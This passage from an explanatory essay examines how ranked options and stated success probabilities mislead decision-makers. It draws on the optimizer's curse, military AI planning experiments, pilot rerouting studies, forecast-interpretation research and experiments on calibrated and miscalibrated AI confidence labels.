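Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. It combines the estimate with what is already known about similar options, the *prior*, and so pulls extreme numbers back towards the average:

corrected estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

Here, m is the average true chance of comparable options, τ is the standard deviation of their true chances, and σ is the standard deviation of the estimation error. With m at 0.60, τ at 0.05 and σ at 0.10, the fraction in brackets is 0.0025 / 0.0125, or 0.2. An estimate of 0.71 becomes 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.11, or about 0.62. The correction is large because the options' true chances vary much less than the estimation errors, so most of the gap between a high estimate and the average is due to luck.

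The original estimates were unbiased but not calibrated. If the prior is right and the errors are independent, the corrected number is calibrated, because it is the average true chance of all options that receive an estimate of 0.71. It therefore needs no further adjustment for the option's rank.

Shrinkage can also change the order of the options. An estimate of 0.71 with an error of 0.10, roughly the error expected from 24 past cases, falls to 0.62. An estimate of 0.67 based on about 270 cases has an error of 0.03 and falls only to 0.65, so the second option should rank higher.

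The same assumptions show what happens when a system generates more options:

| Number of options | Average estimate of the top option | Its average true chance | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.26 |

The longer lists do contain slightly better options, but the top number rises much faster than the true chance behind it.

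### When the correction fails

*Shared errors.* Comparing the options with one another can't reveal an error that they all share. If a simulator's sandbags seal too well, it may overstate every repair's chance of success by 0.15. A repair that would have been estimated at 0.71 is then estimated at 0.86. Shrinking that estimate towards m = 0.60, the success rate in real records, gives 0.65 and removes most of the shared error. But if the engineers used the average of the estimates on the list as m, m would also be 0.15 too high, and the result would be 0.77.

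The right correction to an estimate depends on the prior, meaning the average and spread of the true chances, which is unknown. If the average is 0.60 but the spread is 0.15 instead of 0.05, an estimate of 0.71 should become 0.68. If the spread is 0.05 but the average is 0.40 instead of 0.60, it should become 0.46. The same estimate can therefore end up above the gate's break-even probability of 0.625 or far below it.

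The formula assumes that all the options come from one population. If evacuations nearly always succeed, the formula should not lower an evacuation's estimate from 0.95 to 0.67 just because repairs average 0.60. Each kind of action needs its own average and spread, calculated from its own records.

Organisations with plenty of records can do better. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its method gave less bias and more reliable intervals than existing methods, both in simulations and at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. The method is meant for high-volume production systems, and a flood service with six repairs a year doesn't have comparable data. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, says that one correction is unlikely to suit every purpose, partly because removing bias from an estimate tends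 to make it more variable.

Good calibration on past cases is not enough protection either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates the real problem of assigning refugees to cities, but in a version where no policy could raise employment above the level of random assignment. The usual method, which chooses assignments with a model fitted to past records and then predicts their results with a model of the same kind, still produced estimated gains of about 60%. Published estimates for real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't prove that the real gains are zero. One of the teams behind those estimates has started checking them without a model, and Bastani and colleagues call the preliminary results promising.

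They also show mathematically that large false gains are possible even if the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated, past assignments were random, and separate halves of the data are used to choose and evaluate the policy. A model's errors may be small on the decisions people made in the past and large on those an optimiser selects. Relying on a model to evaluate such policies is a common mistake, made in 53 of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from them. For a system that ranks actions, it is therefore useful to check whether the options it ranked first succeeded as often as it stated. Checking all its estimates together could miss the problem.

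### Three hundred options per problem

The US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) show how many options software can now produce. In DASH 2, seven teams had two weeks to build tools that match available weapons to an identified target. According to the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving situation.

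Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as the human crews, and that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 would contain 90 invalid options. Major General Robert Claude said that not all the machine's plans were viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Ranking may not push such plans down the list, because if the scoring also ignores the weather, a plan that makes no allowance for it can look faster or cheaper than a sound one and rise towards the top.

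DASH 3 tested tools that generate whole courses of action. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans that people made in about 19 minutes. Because the 97% comes from the best of several tools, the comparison may exaggerate that tool's advantage through the optimizer's curse. Ohlund gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the human planners outside their normal training and put them under stress, and the company behind the best tool had carefully reformatted the briefing data for it.

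The inputs in that briefing included the probabilities that particular weapons would defeat a given target, but neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports that any tool displayed a chance of success beside a plan. The experiments therefore show at what scale tools can generate and rank options, but not how people respond to the odds. Many of the 300 options also presumably differed only in detail and shared most of their errors. Because the options would be far from independent, the top one's chance of success would be overstated by less than the 0.26 in the table above.

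### Options that never appear

A commander with two minutes to choose among 300 plans can read only four of them at 30 seconds each, and the ranking determines which four. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes more extreme workflows, in which software removes all but one option before the commander sees any. The commander's job then changes from choosing an option to approving one.

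Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, where people can still see the alternatives, because the remedy is different. Training people to be sceptical of visible advice doesn't reveal options they were never shown. He therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must present competing hypotheses, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty, even if that takes longer. He makes an exception for defences such as missile interception, where seconds decide the outcome.

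A missing option can also make a stated chance of success look good enough when it isn't, because the break-even probability depends on the best alternative. In the opening example, the temporary repair needed a 0.806 chance of holding to be better than the relief gate. If the system leaves out the gate and the best remaining alternative is evacuation, with a loss of 35, the repair needs only a 0.65 chance. The repair's stated chance of 0.71 then seems high enough, although the gate would have reduced the expected loss from 29 to 19.4.

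Talbert's evidence consists of examples. In one, a training exercise, an AI system monitoring hotel cameras gave low priority to the feed that showed a disguised man leaving by a side exit, and an analyst found him later by rewinding the footage. In another, Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but Talbert concedes that the crews could see the contrary evidence, which makes it a case of automation bias. The argument is plausible, but examples can't show how often filtering removes a better option or whether people would have found that option without AI.

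### Thirty pilots and four storms

An older experiment tests a milder version of the trap, in which the computer offers one option and the person can still look for others. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, reroute flights around bad weather. Ten could only draw routes themselves, while the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer also suggested a route as soon as each case began. The computer showed no chances of success, and the study describes no strict deadline.

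Each cell below gives the number of pilots out of ten in the drawing, on-request and automatic groups, in that order.

| Case | The computer's route | Explored more than one direction in detail | Chose the computer's route or direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable | 4, 0, 0 | 2, 9, 9 |
| 2 | More efficient than the alternative | 8, 5, 4 | 6, 9, 10 |
| 3 | Poor | 5, 3, 9 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 4 | Slightly faster, but the storm was drifting towards it | 6, 5, 9 | 5, 5, 7 |

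Case 1 looks most like the triage trap. Pilots who had the computer's help hardly explored, and nearly all of them took its route. Most of those who drew their own stayed further from the storm. Drawing a route leg by leg made them zoom in on the point where it passed close to the forecast storm, and they began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The pilots with the computer's help checked the finished route on a national map, where it looked fine. No harm resulted, because all the routes were acceptable.

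In Case 3, the computer treated the forecast as certain and suggested a route between two severe storms. Four of the ten pilots who received this suggestion automatically accepted it, while one of the ten who drew their own routes chose that path. Layton and colleagues treat this as a serious warning about design, but with groups this small, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the design had no effect.

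The pilots' behaviour in Case 3 also doesn't fit Talbert's account. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored more than one direction, which was more pilots than in either other group. Several worked out the better western route but judged it more strictly than the computer's suggestion. They rejected the western route because part of it had moderate turbulence, then went back to the computer's suggestion by default without questioning the forecast around it.

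*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, a 1997 follow-up by Smith and co-authors, covers 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights. It concludes that a suggestion early in a person's own analysis can affect how they assess the situation and evaluate the alternatives, and that a poor one can strongly influence them towards a poor decision. The 1994 figures are only weak evidence that the timing is to blame, since three of the ten pilots who had to ask for a route also chose the bad one in Case 3.

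### When generated options widen the search

Case 2 is evidence for the other side. Tailwinds made the northern route faster, but four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group never looked at the wind map. All ten pilots with an automatic suggestion went north, although fewer of them had compared both directions. A good suggestion can thus improve the decision while making the person search less. Drawing routes was also laborious. In Case 3, two pilots made six attempts each before settling on a route, which someone with two minutes would not have had time to do. Another pilot flew all the way around the storm, using 24% more fuel than the sensible western route needed.

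The DASH experiments point the same way but measured different outcomes. Breaking Defense reported that, in the Air Force's initial analysis of DASH 1, digital aids doubled the number of problems people could address and tripled the number of valid solutions. One DASH 3 participant told Henley that some of the machine's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. These figures don't show whether anyone chose a better plan.

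A longer list helps more when the differences between the options' true chances are large compared with the errors in the estimates. If true chances have a spread of 0.15 and the errors 0.05, going from five options to 20 raises the top option's true chance from about 0.77 to 0.87, and its estimate with 20 options is only 0.03 too high. With the earlier spread of 0.05 and errors of 0.10, the same increase in options raises the top option's true chance by less than 0.02.

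Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer show the best route in each direction, so that the pilot has to compare them. They warn that people may then fixate on those routes and miss a better one. Neither they nor the DASH teams report testing how many options to show or in what order. Adding stated chances to this design would create another problem if the system generated more versions of one action than of another. Suppose it produces 20 versions of the repair, each with a true 0.60 chance, and one relief-gate plan with a true 0.64 chance. If every estimate has an error of 0.10, the highest repair estimate will average 0.787, and the gate plan will be rated higher only about one time in ten.

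## How people read a single probability

Even if the system's numbers are accurate and the controller looks at only one of them, the phrase "0.71 chance of success" can mislead. The first problem is that the controller may misunderstand what the 71% is a percentage of.

### What the percentage refers to

A probability for a single event, such as "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow", doesn't specify its *reference class*, the set of cases in which the event happened 30% of the time. Readers supply a class, and they may not notice that the forecaster had a different one in mind. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what the forecast meant. Meteorologists mean that when the weather is like today's, some rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose that answer, but only a fifth to a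 third of people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan did. The most common answer in all four European cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and others thought it would rain in 30% of the area. Both readings treat rain as certain.

The wording of the correct option, "on 30% of the days like tomorrow", is hard to follow, which may explain part of this result. But people also gave the wrong readings in their own words, and a few in New York and Berlin thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. That last mistake is easy to make with an AI system, because some systems do report the share of answers that agree.

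People who had lived with percentage forecasts for more of their lives were slightly more likely to choose the correct answer (a correlation of 0.2). Susan Joslyn, a cognitive psychologist, described the same confusion about area and time among Americans in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009).

The confusion hardly affected the one decision that Gigerenzer and colleagues asked about. People who read the percentage correctly would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain on average, and those who thought it referred to time or area would take one at 54% or 51%. The confusion can matter more when the number describes the result of an action. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients had one,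 but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. In the same way, a controller could take a 0.71 chance that a repair will hold to mean that about 71% of the bank will hold, and plan for a partial success that isn't possible.

### Reading 0.71 as "yes"

Someone who must either act or not act can easily turn a probability into a yes or a no. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that journalists did this, converting percentages into "it will rain" or "it will not rain". A reader who treats everything above one half as a yes will handle 0.55 and 0.95 alike, although an action with a break-even probability of 0.8 is worth taking only at 0.95. The umbrella answers fit this habit. Carrying an umbrella is little trouble, so a cut-off well below 50% would make sense for many people, yet the averages were just above 50%. But the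 averages don't show how many individuals used one half as their cut-off.

A person who has read 0.71 as "yes" will see a failure as a mistake in the forecast. In November 2016 the American forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton about a 71% chance of winning the presidency, and many commentators called the forecast wrong when she lost. One miss doesn't prove a forecast wrong. Friedman (2025) makes this point in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* with the example of a general who loses a battle after putting the chance of winning at 70%.

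A single outcome does carry some information, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose a controller thinks it equally likely that repairs given 0.71 really succeed 71% of the time or only 60% of the time. After one failure, the probability that 0.71 is the true rate is

0.29 / (0.29 + 0.40) ≈ 0.42

so the controller's belief should fall only from 50% to 42%. The result is very different for an extreme number. If the system says 0.99, and the controller thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.80, one failure lowers the first possibility from 50% to about 5%. Losing faith in a system after one miss is therefore reasonable if it claimed near-certainty, and unreasonable if it said 0.71.

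People seem to change course too readily after a bad result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) reports an experiment in which 26 video-game players commanded a simulated naval force with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. The players adjusted their strategy more after a poor game than after a good one, and they often blamed an adviser or a decision that had little to do with the failure. Some players saw a confidence figure beside each recommendation, but it came from the probability that the AI's policy would choose that action, not the action's chance of success. The experiment therefore shows how people react to outcomes but doesn't test whether they can judge a stated probability fairly.

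### How much weight people give 0.71 in a choice

People can understand a probability correctly and still not use it at face value. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, described this with a *decision weight*, the number that takes the place of the probability when people choose between gambles. For gains, their formula is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability and γ measures how far a person's choices depart from it. With γ at 1 there is no distortion. The median value in their study, which asked 25 graduate students about hypothetical sums of money, was 0.61. For a stated chance of 0.71 this gives

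w(0.71) = 0.811 / (0.811 + 0.470)^(1/0.61) ≈ 0.54

The outer columns below show how the weights would change for people with other values of γ.

| Stated chance | Weight, γ = 0.5 | Weight, γ = 0.61 | Weight, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the median, raising a chance from 0.71 to 0.81 adds less than 0.08 to its weight, while raising it from 0.90 to certainty adds 0.29. An option presented as certain therefore has a large advantage over one with good odds.

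The weight of 0.54 describes people's choices, not their beliefs. Someone may prefer a sure 55 to a 0.71 chance of 100 while fully accepting that 71 of 100 such gambles pay out. With Tversky and Kahneman's allowance for the declining value of larger gains, the median person would value that gamble at only about 50. Such a person gives the stated chance less weight than its face value, which is the opposite of trusting it too much. In the table, overweighting occurs at small probabilities such as 0.05, and its size varies from person to person.

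The weight people give a probability also depends on whether they are thinking about a gain or a loss. At the median γ for losses, 0.69, a 0.29 chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.32. Someone who thinks of an option as a 0.71 chance of gaining something might therefore see it as much weaker than its odds, while someone who thinks of the same option as a 0.29 chance of losing something might weight it almost correctly.

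All these weights come from one-time choices between gambles that people read about. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a doctoral dissertation, reviews evidence that rare events seem less likely to people who have experienced many trials than to people who have only read the odds. A controller who has seen hundreds of embankments survive may therefore give too little weight to a small chance of collapse, while a newcomer looking at the same screen may give it too much.

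### Whether two decimals look better founded

A probability of "0.71" looks measured, while "about 0.7" looks like a judgement. The second decimal doesn't show how strong the evidence is. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) stress the difference between the probability of a judgement and the analyst's confidence in it. Critics of numerical probabilities worry that readers will confuse the two. A 2007 American intelligence estimate avoided numerical ratings on the ground that they would imply more rigour than its writers intended.

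Some psychological research supports this worry. The *confidence heuristic* is the tendency to assume that a confident speaker is knowledgeable. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, showed people two financial advisers' estimates of the chance that various stocks would rise. People tended to prefer the adviser with the more extreme estimates, even though that adviser was overconfident.

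This finding concerns how close a number is to 0 or 1, not how many decimals it has. It is still worrying for AI systems, because an overconfident system that gives 0.95 may seem more expert than an accurate one that gives 0.71. Readers' own overconfidence could make this worse. Friedman collected more than 60,000 probability estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 countries. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true less than 60% of the time. Someone this overconfident could find a well-calibrated 0.71 timid, even though statements given that probability would be true more often than the ones they rate at 90%.

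The most direct test of whether numbers create a false sense of rigour found no sign that they do. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave people short fictional scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and military aid to local forces. Half the participants read the odds in words such as "likely", and the other half read percentages. Both groups rated their support for the action on a seven-point scale. If numbers made a plan look better founded, the group that read percentages should have supported it more.

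| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 national security officials | All three | −0.10 (within chance) |
| 199 other national security officials | Hostage rescue only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 online participants | All three | −0.45 |

Support for waiting for more information also rose when the chances were given as numbers, by almost one point among the 199 officials. This seems inconsistent with the idea that percentages make people think the evidence is complete. The first group of officials fits the findings less well, since their support hardly changed overall, although it fell by 0.92 in the version of the hostage scenario with middling odds.

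This scenario suggests two explanations for the fall. In the verbal version, the hostages are "likely" to be in a certain compound, and soldiers are "very likely" to be able to rescue them if they are there. The numerical version puts these chances at 65% and 80%. Multiplying them gives a 52% chance of rescue, but "likely" and "very likely" together still sound like good odds.

The other possible explanation is that the people who read numbers were less keen simply because the experiment gave them a worse plan. Friedman and colleagues cite a review of how people usually understand words for probability, which puts "likely" at 69%, "very likely" at 85% and "unlikely" at 16%. On those readings, the plan in words has a 59% chance of rescuing the hostages and a 16% chance of harming civilians. In the numerical version, those chances are 52% and 35%.

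The experiment also used no decimals, and all its percentages were multiples of five, so it didn't test whether false precision makes 0.71 more persuasive than 0.70. That effect is plausible but unproven.

### Words instead of numbers

The best-known case against stating probabilities in words comes from the Bay of Pigs invasion. Early in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro, and reported that it had a "fair chance" of success. Brigadier General David Gray, one of the officers behind the review, later said that this meant odds of about three to one against. A reader could easily take "fair" to mean better than even. President Kennedy approved the invasion, which collapsed within three days. The phrase can't fully explain his decision, because it described an earlier version of the plan with a different landing site, and he had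 other reasons for going ahead.

Numbers caused a different difficulty fifty years later, before the 2011 raid on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Obama's advisers disagreed about the chance that Osama bin Laden was living there. Published accounts give estimates from 40% or lower up to 95%, and report that Obama treated the question as roughly fifty-fifty, which discarded information. Averaging is a sensible way to combine estimates when people have studied the same evidence and disagree about what it means, and the average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, for example, is about 69%. Obama ordered the raid anyway, so treating the chances as even didn't change the decision. If the advisers had used words, they might never have discovered how far apart they were, since 69% and 80% can both pass for "likely". The percentages also referred only to whether bin Laden was there, not to the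 chance that a raid would succeed.

Intelligence agencies have tried to fix the meaning of words such as "likely" with official lists, but the lists don't agree. One American scale divides the range from 0 to 100% into seven equal parts, so that 71% is "likely" and 72% is "very likely". On another, "very likely" starts at 80%. In a 2015 memorandum, the US Defense Intelligence Agency listed 34 terms and told analysts not to use percentages for likelihood. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) found that readers understood the official American and British lists less well than lists based on evidence about how people use the words.

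Words did better than percentages when people had to produce the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked 208 officials and 1,561 online participants for the chances that statements about foreign policy were true. Brier scores were worse for those who answered in percentages than for those who chose from seven verbal terms, by 14% among the officials and 11% among the online participants. The percentage group used the ends of the scale more, and their extreme answers were often wrong. The gap fell to 6% and 4% when the researchers scored each word by its usual meaning, and there was no measurable difference among the better-performing half of participants.

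Friedman's later, larger study found similar overconfidence in judgments expressed in words and in numbers, so percentages themselves probably aren't the cause. After officials spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence, their average Brier score improved from 0.291 to 0.274, still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. These results matter when a human planner has to estimate the probability, but they aren't evidence against showing people one calculated by a well-calibrated system.

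### Better choices with numerical weather forecasts

The strongest evidence for numerical probabilities comes from experiments in which people use them repeatedly. Joslyn and LeClerc published on one such task in 2012, and LeClerc's dissertation describes a version in which students decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice on each of 120 simulated winter days. Salting cost $1,000. Not salting cost nothing if the night stayed above freezing and $6,000 if it didn't, so salting saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six (about 17%). After each decision the students saw the actual temperature, and they could win a few real dollars by managing the budget well.

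LeClerc analysed the results of 284 students in four groups. One group saw only the forecast temperature. The second also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and the third saw it as a number of days in 100. The fourth saw the temperature and a computer's recommendation based on the 17% rule, but not the chance of freezing. The table covers students who began with the more accurate forecasts. Avoidable loss is the expected cost of their decisions minus that of the best possible policy. The last two columns cover days when the chance of freezing was between 10% and 23%, close to the threshold.

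| Forecast shown | Avoidable loss per day | Salted when it didn't pay | Failed to salt when it paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 30% | 51% |
| Temperature and recommendation | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| Temperature and days in 100 | $205 | 21% | 54% |

Seeing the percentage reduced students' avoidable loss by about a third compared with seeing the temperature alone. The recommendation brought no measurable improvement, although anyone who always followed it would have had no avoidable loss. Students who saw the percentage also trusted the forecasts more, with average ratings of 2.6 and 2.8 out of 5, compared with 2.1 for those who saw only the temperature.

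The last column shows that, near the threshold, students who saw the percentage skipped salting on almost two thirds of the days when it was worth the cost. They seem to have read a 20% chance of freezing as "no". Of the 155 students who saw the odds in either form, only two said they had compared the cost of salting with the penalty. A minority described a cut-off, which averaged about 31% among those who saw percentages and 27 in 100 among those who saw days in 100, both well above the 17% threshold. Seeing the odds helped students tell dangerous nights from safe ones, but few worked out how likely freezing had to be before salting was worth the cost.

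LeClerc also doubled the typical error in half of the forecasts and adjusted the stated chances to match. In those forecasts, the chance of freezing was at least 26% every day, so the best policy was to salt every time. The less accurate forecasts raised the avoidable loss by less for students who saw the percentage (from $91 to $355 a day) than for those who saw only the temperature (from $140 to $521).

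The order of the forecasts mattered a great deal. Among students who met the inaccurate forecasts first, those who saw the odds did no better than those who didn't, even after the forecasts improved. This group also trusted the later, more accurate forecasts less than students who had started with them. The large early misses apparently made students distrust the stated chances, even though those chances had realistically reflected how likely such misses were.

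*Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, a 2022 review, is consistent with LeClerc's main result. It concludes that if probabilities are presented well, ordinary people can understand them and generally make better decisions with them.

Most of the differences between the salting task and an emergency made the stated chances easier to use in the task. The students knew what each mistake would cost, and the chances were reliable because LeClerc had generated the temperatures from them. The students had one possible action, while a controller may have to compare several. Their decisions also didn't affect the chance of frost, whereas a success probability concerns the effect of an action, which is harder to estimate and to check afterwards. The students had 120 attempts with immediate feedback, and a bad night cost them only part of a game budget. A person who faces a serious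 flood once in a career can't learn from the results of many decisions, and if the first forecasts in that flood are poor, LeClerc's results give little reason to expect the stated chances to help.

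## What happens when AI advice carries a confidence figure

LeClerc's students saw a chance of frost and decided for themselves what to do. An AI system usually gives advice as well, and a confidence figure beside the advice should help people judge when to follow it. Most experiments on such figures concern the AI's confidence in an answer, and none of those described here tested time limits. People clearly respond to the figures, but the figures often don't improve their decisions.

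### Labels that point the right way, and labels that don't

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The "AI" was a script that answered ten of the 20 puzzles correctly. It was still a better guide than most participants' own judgement, since people in a pilot study had solved only about 26%.

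The researchers called a label well calibrated if it gave high confidence to a correct answer or low confidence to a wrong one. Eight puzzles had well-calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated labels, where this was reversed, and five had medium-confidence labels. Compared with each person's own first answers to the same puzzles, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the well-calibrated puzzles, so someone who started at 26% would reach 46%. On the miscalibrated puzzles it rose by two points, which could be due to chance.

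Confidence labels misled people both when they were too high and when they were too low. When the AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence, people who had started out right abandoned their answer about a third of the time, compared with about an eighth of the time when its confidence was low. When the AI was right but its confidence was low, people who had started out wrong corrected themselves about a seventh of the time, compared with more than half the time when its confidence was high. Participants also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 out of 4), while calibration hardly affected their ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

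The 20-point gain overstates what a calibrated number can do. A system that is calibrated in the usual sense is still wrong 29 times in every 100 when it states a confidence of 0.71. The eight well-calibrated puzzles included no such errors, because the label always correctly indicated whether the advice was right. Fregosi and colleagues therefore compared a perfect hint with a perfectly misleading one, which is closer to a test of discrimination than of calibration. The two sets of puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. Nobody saw the advice without a label, so the experiment can't show how much the label added.

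### Ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI's average stated confidence but kept its accuracy the same. Participants identified whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and then answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time, and people without help were right 65% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third.

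The first experiment had 126 participants, 42 in each group, who practised on ten photos without feedback and then judged 30 more. The second experiment gave another 126 people the same task, but the researchers told them before practice whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and during practice whether each answer was right.

| AI's average confidence | Warning | Noticed the miscalibration | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy (points) |
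|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 29% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 76% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| 70% (accurate) | No | – | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 70% (accurate) | Yes | – | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | No | 26% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 74% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

Misuse means switching to a wrong AI answer, and disuse means not switching to a correct one. The disuse rates look high partly because they seem to include photos on which the person already agreed with the AI, so the differences between groups are more informative than the rates themselves.

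When people received no warning, a ten-point error in the AI's stated confidence, in either direction, lowered their accuracy by about five points, or roughly one and a half photos in 30. These effects are fairly large relative to the variation among participants, at 0.6 standard deviations for the overconfident AI and 0.7 for the underconfident one. The overconfident AI mainly increased misuse, and the underconfident AI mainly increased disuse. In both cases, most people thought the confidence figures were accurate.

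The warning helped people notice that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated, but not correct for it. When participants learned that the AI was overconfident, their trust in its answers fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the answers were as good as before and only the stated confidence needed discounting. Their misuse fell by ten points, their disuse rose by seven, and their accuracy hardly changed. Participants who learned that the AI was underconfident should have followed it more, but their trust in its answers also fell, from 5.0 to 4.4, and their disuse did not measurably change.

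The wording may have made this worse. The researchers explained overconfidence with the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as that of the AI in the experiment. Participants received the feedback and the warning together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The AI was also only slightly better than the participants, so they had limited reason to trust it to begin with. Still, the results favour recalibrating the figures before users see them over asking users to correct them mentally.

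### After a few confident mistakes

Miscalibration can do harm even after it has stopped. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which players saw an AI's answers to 60 questions, each with a confidence percentage. For each answer, they judged whether it was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement, and then learned the truth. The questions were about invented events, so players couldn't use their own knowledge. One group saw normal answers throughout. Another saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 normal ones.

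Players who had seen the confident errors bet 5 cents on average, and 78% of their judgements were correct, compared with 7 cents and 89% for players who had seen normal answers. A third group instead saw five correct answers given with low confidence. This harmed their bets less, but their earnings were almost as low, at 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after the confident errors and 5.2 with normal answers.

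The researchers also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Earnings from question 19 on | Average bet, last 20 questions | Correct judgements, last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 193¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 147¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 118¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

Chance could explain the drop in bets after one error, but not the drop after three. Near the end, players who had seen five errors judged the answers almost as well as those who had seen none, but still bet much less. They had apparently relearned how to read the confidence figures but were still less willing to stake money on them. LeClerc's students reacted in much the same way to large early misses.

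It was reasonable for players to bet less immediately after five confident errors. Their slow recovery is more surprising, because the normal confidence figures were so informative. Under the study's design, a player who judged every answer with at least 45% confidence to be right, and every other answer to be wrong, would have been correct about 91% of the time. Players also found out within seconds whether each answer was right. An emergency controller has neither such informative figures nor such quick feedback, so trust would probably take longer to rebuild after a few bad predictions.

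### Why an accurate probability can fail to help

People who receive a probability from an AI usually have to combine it with evidence of their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 professional radiologists did this. The radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities for various diseases, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers scored them against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

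The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' own estimates moved towards the AI's, so they were not ignoring it. Their diagnoses improved when the AI's predictions were very confident and got worse when the predictions were uncertain. The AI also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident. This harm could not occur if the radiologists combined evidence correctly, because they would give the AI's probabilities only the weight they deserved, even if that was zero.

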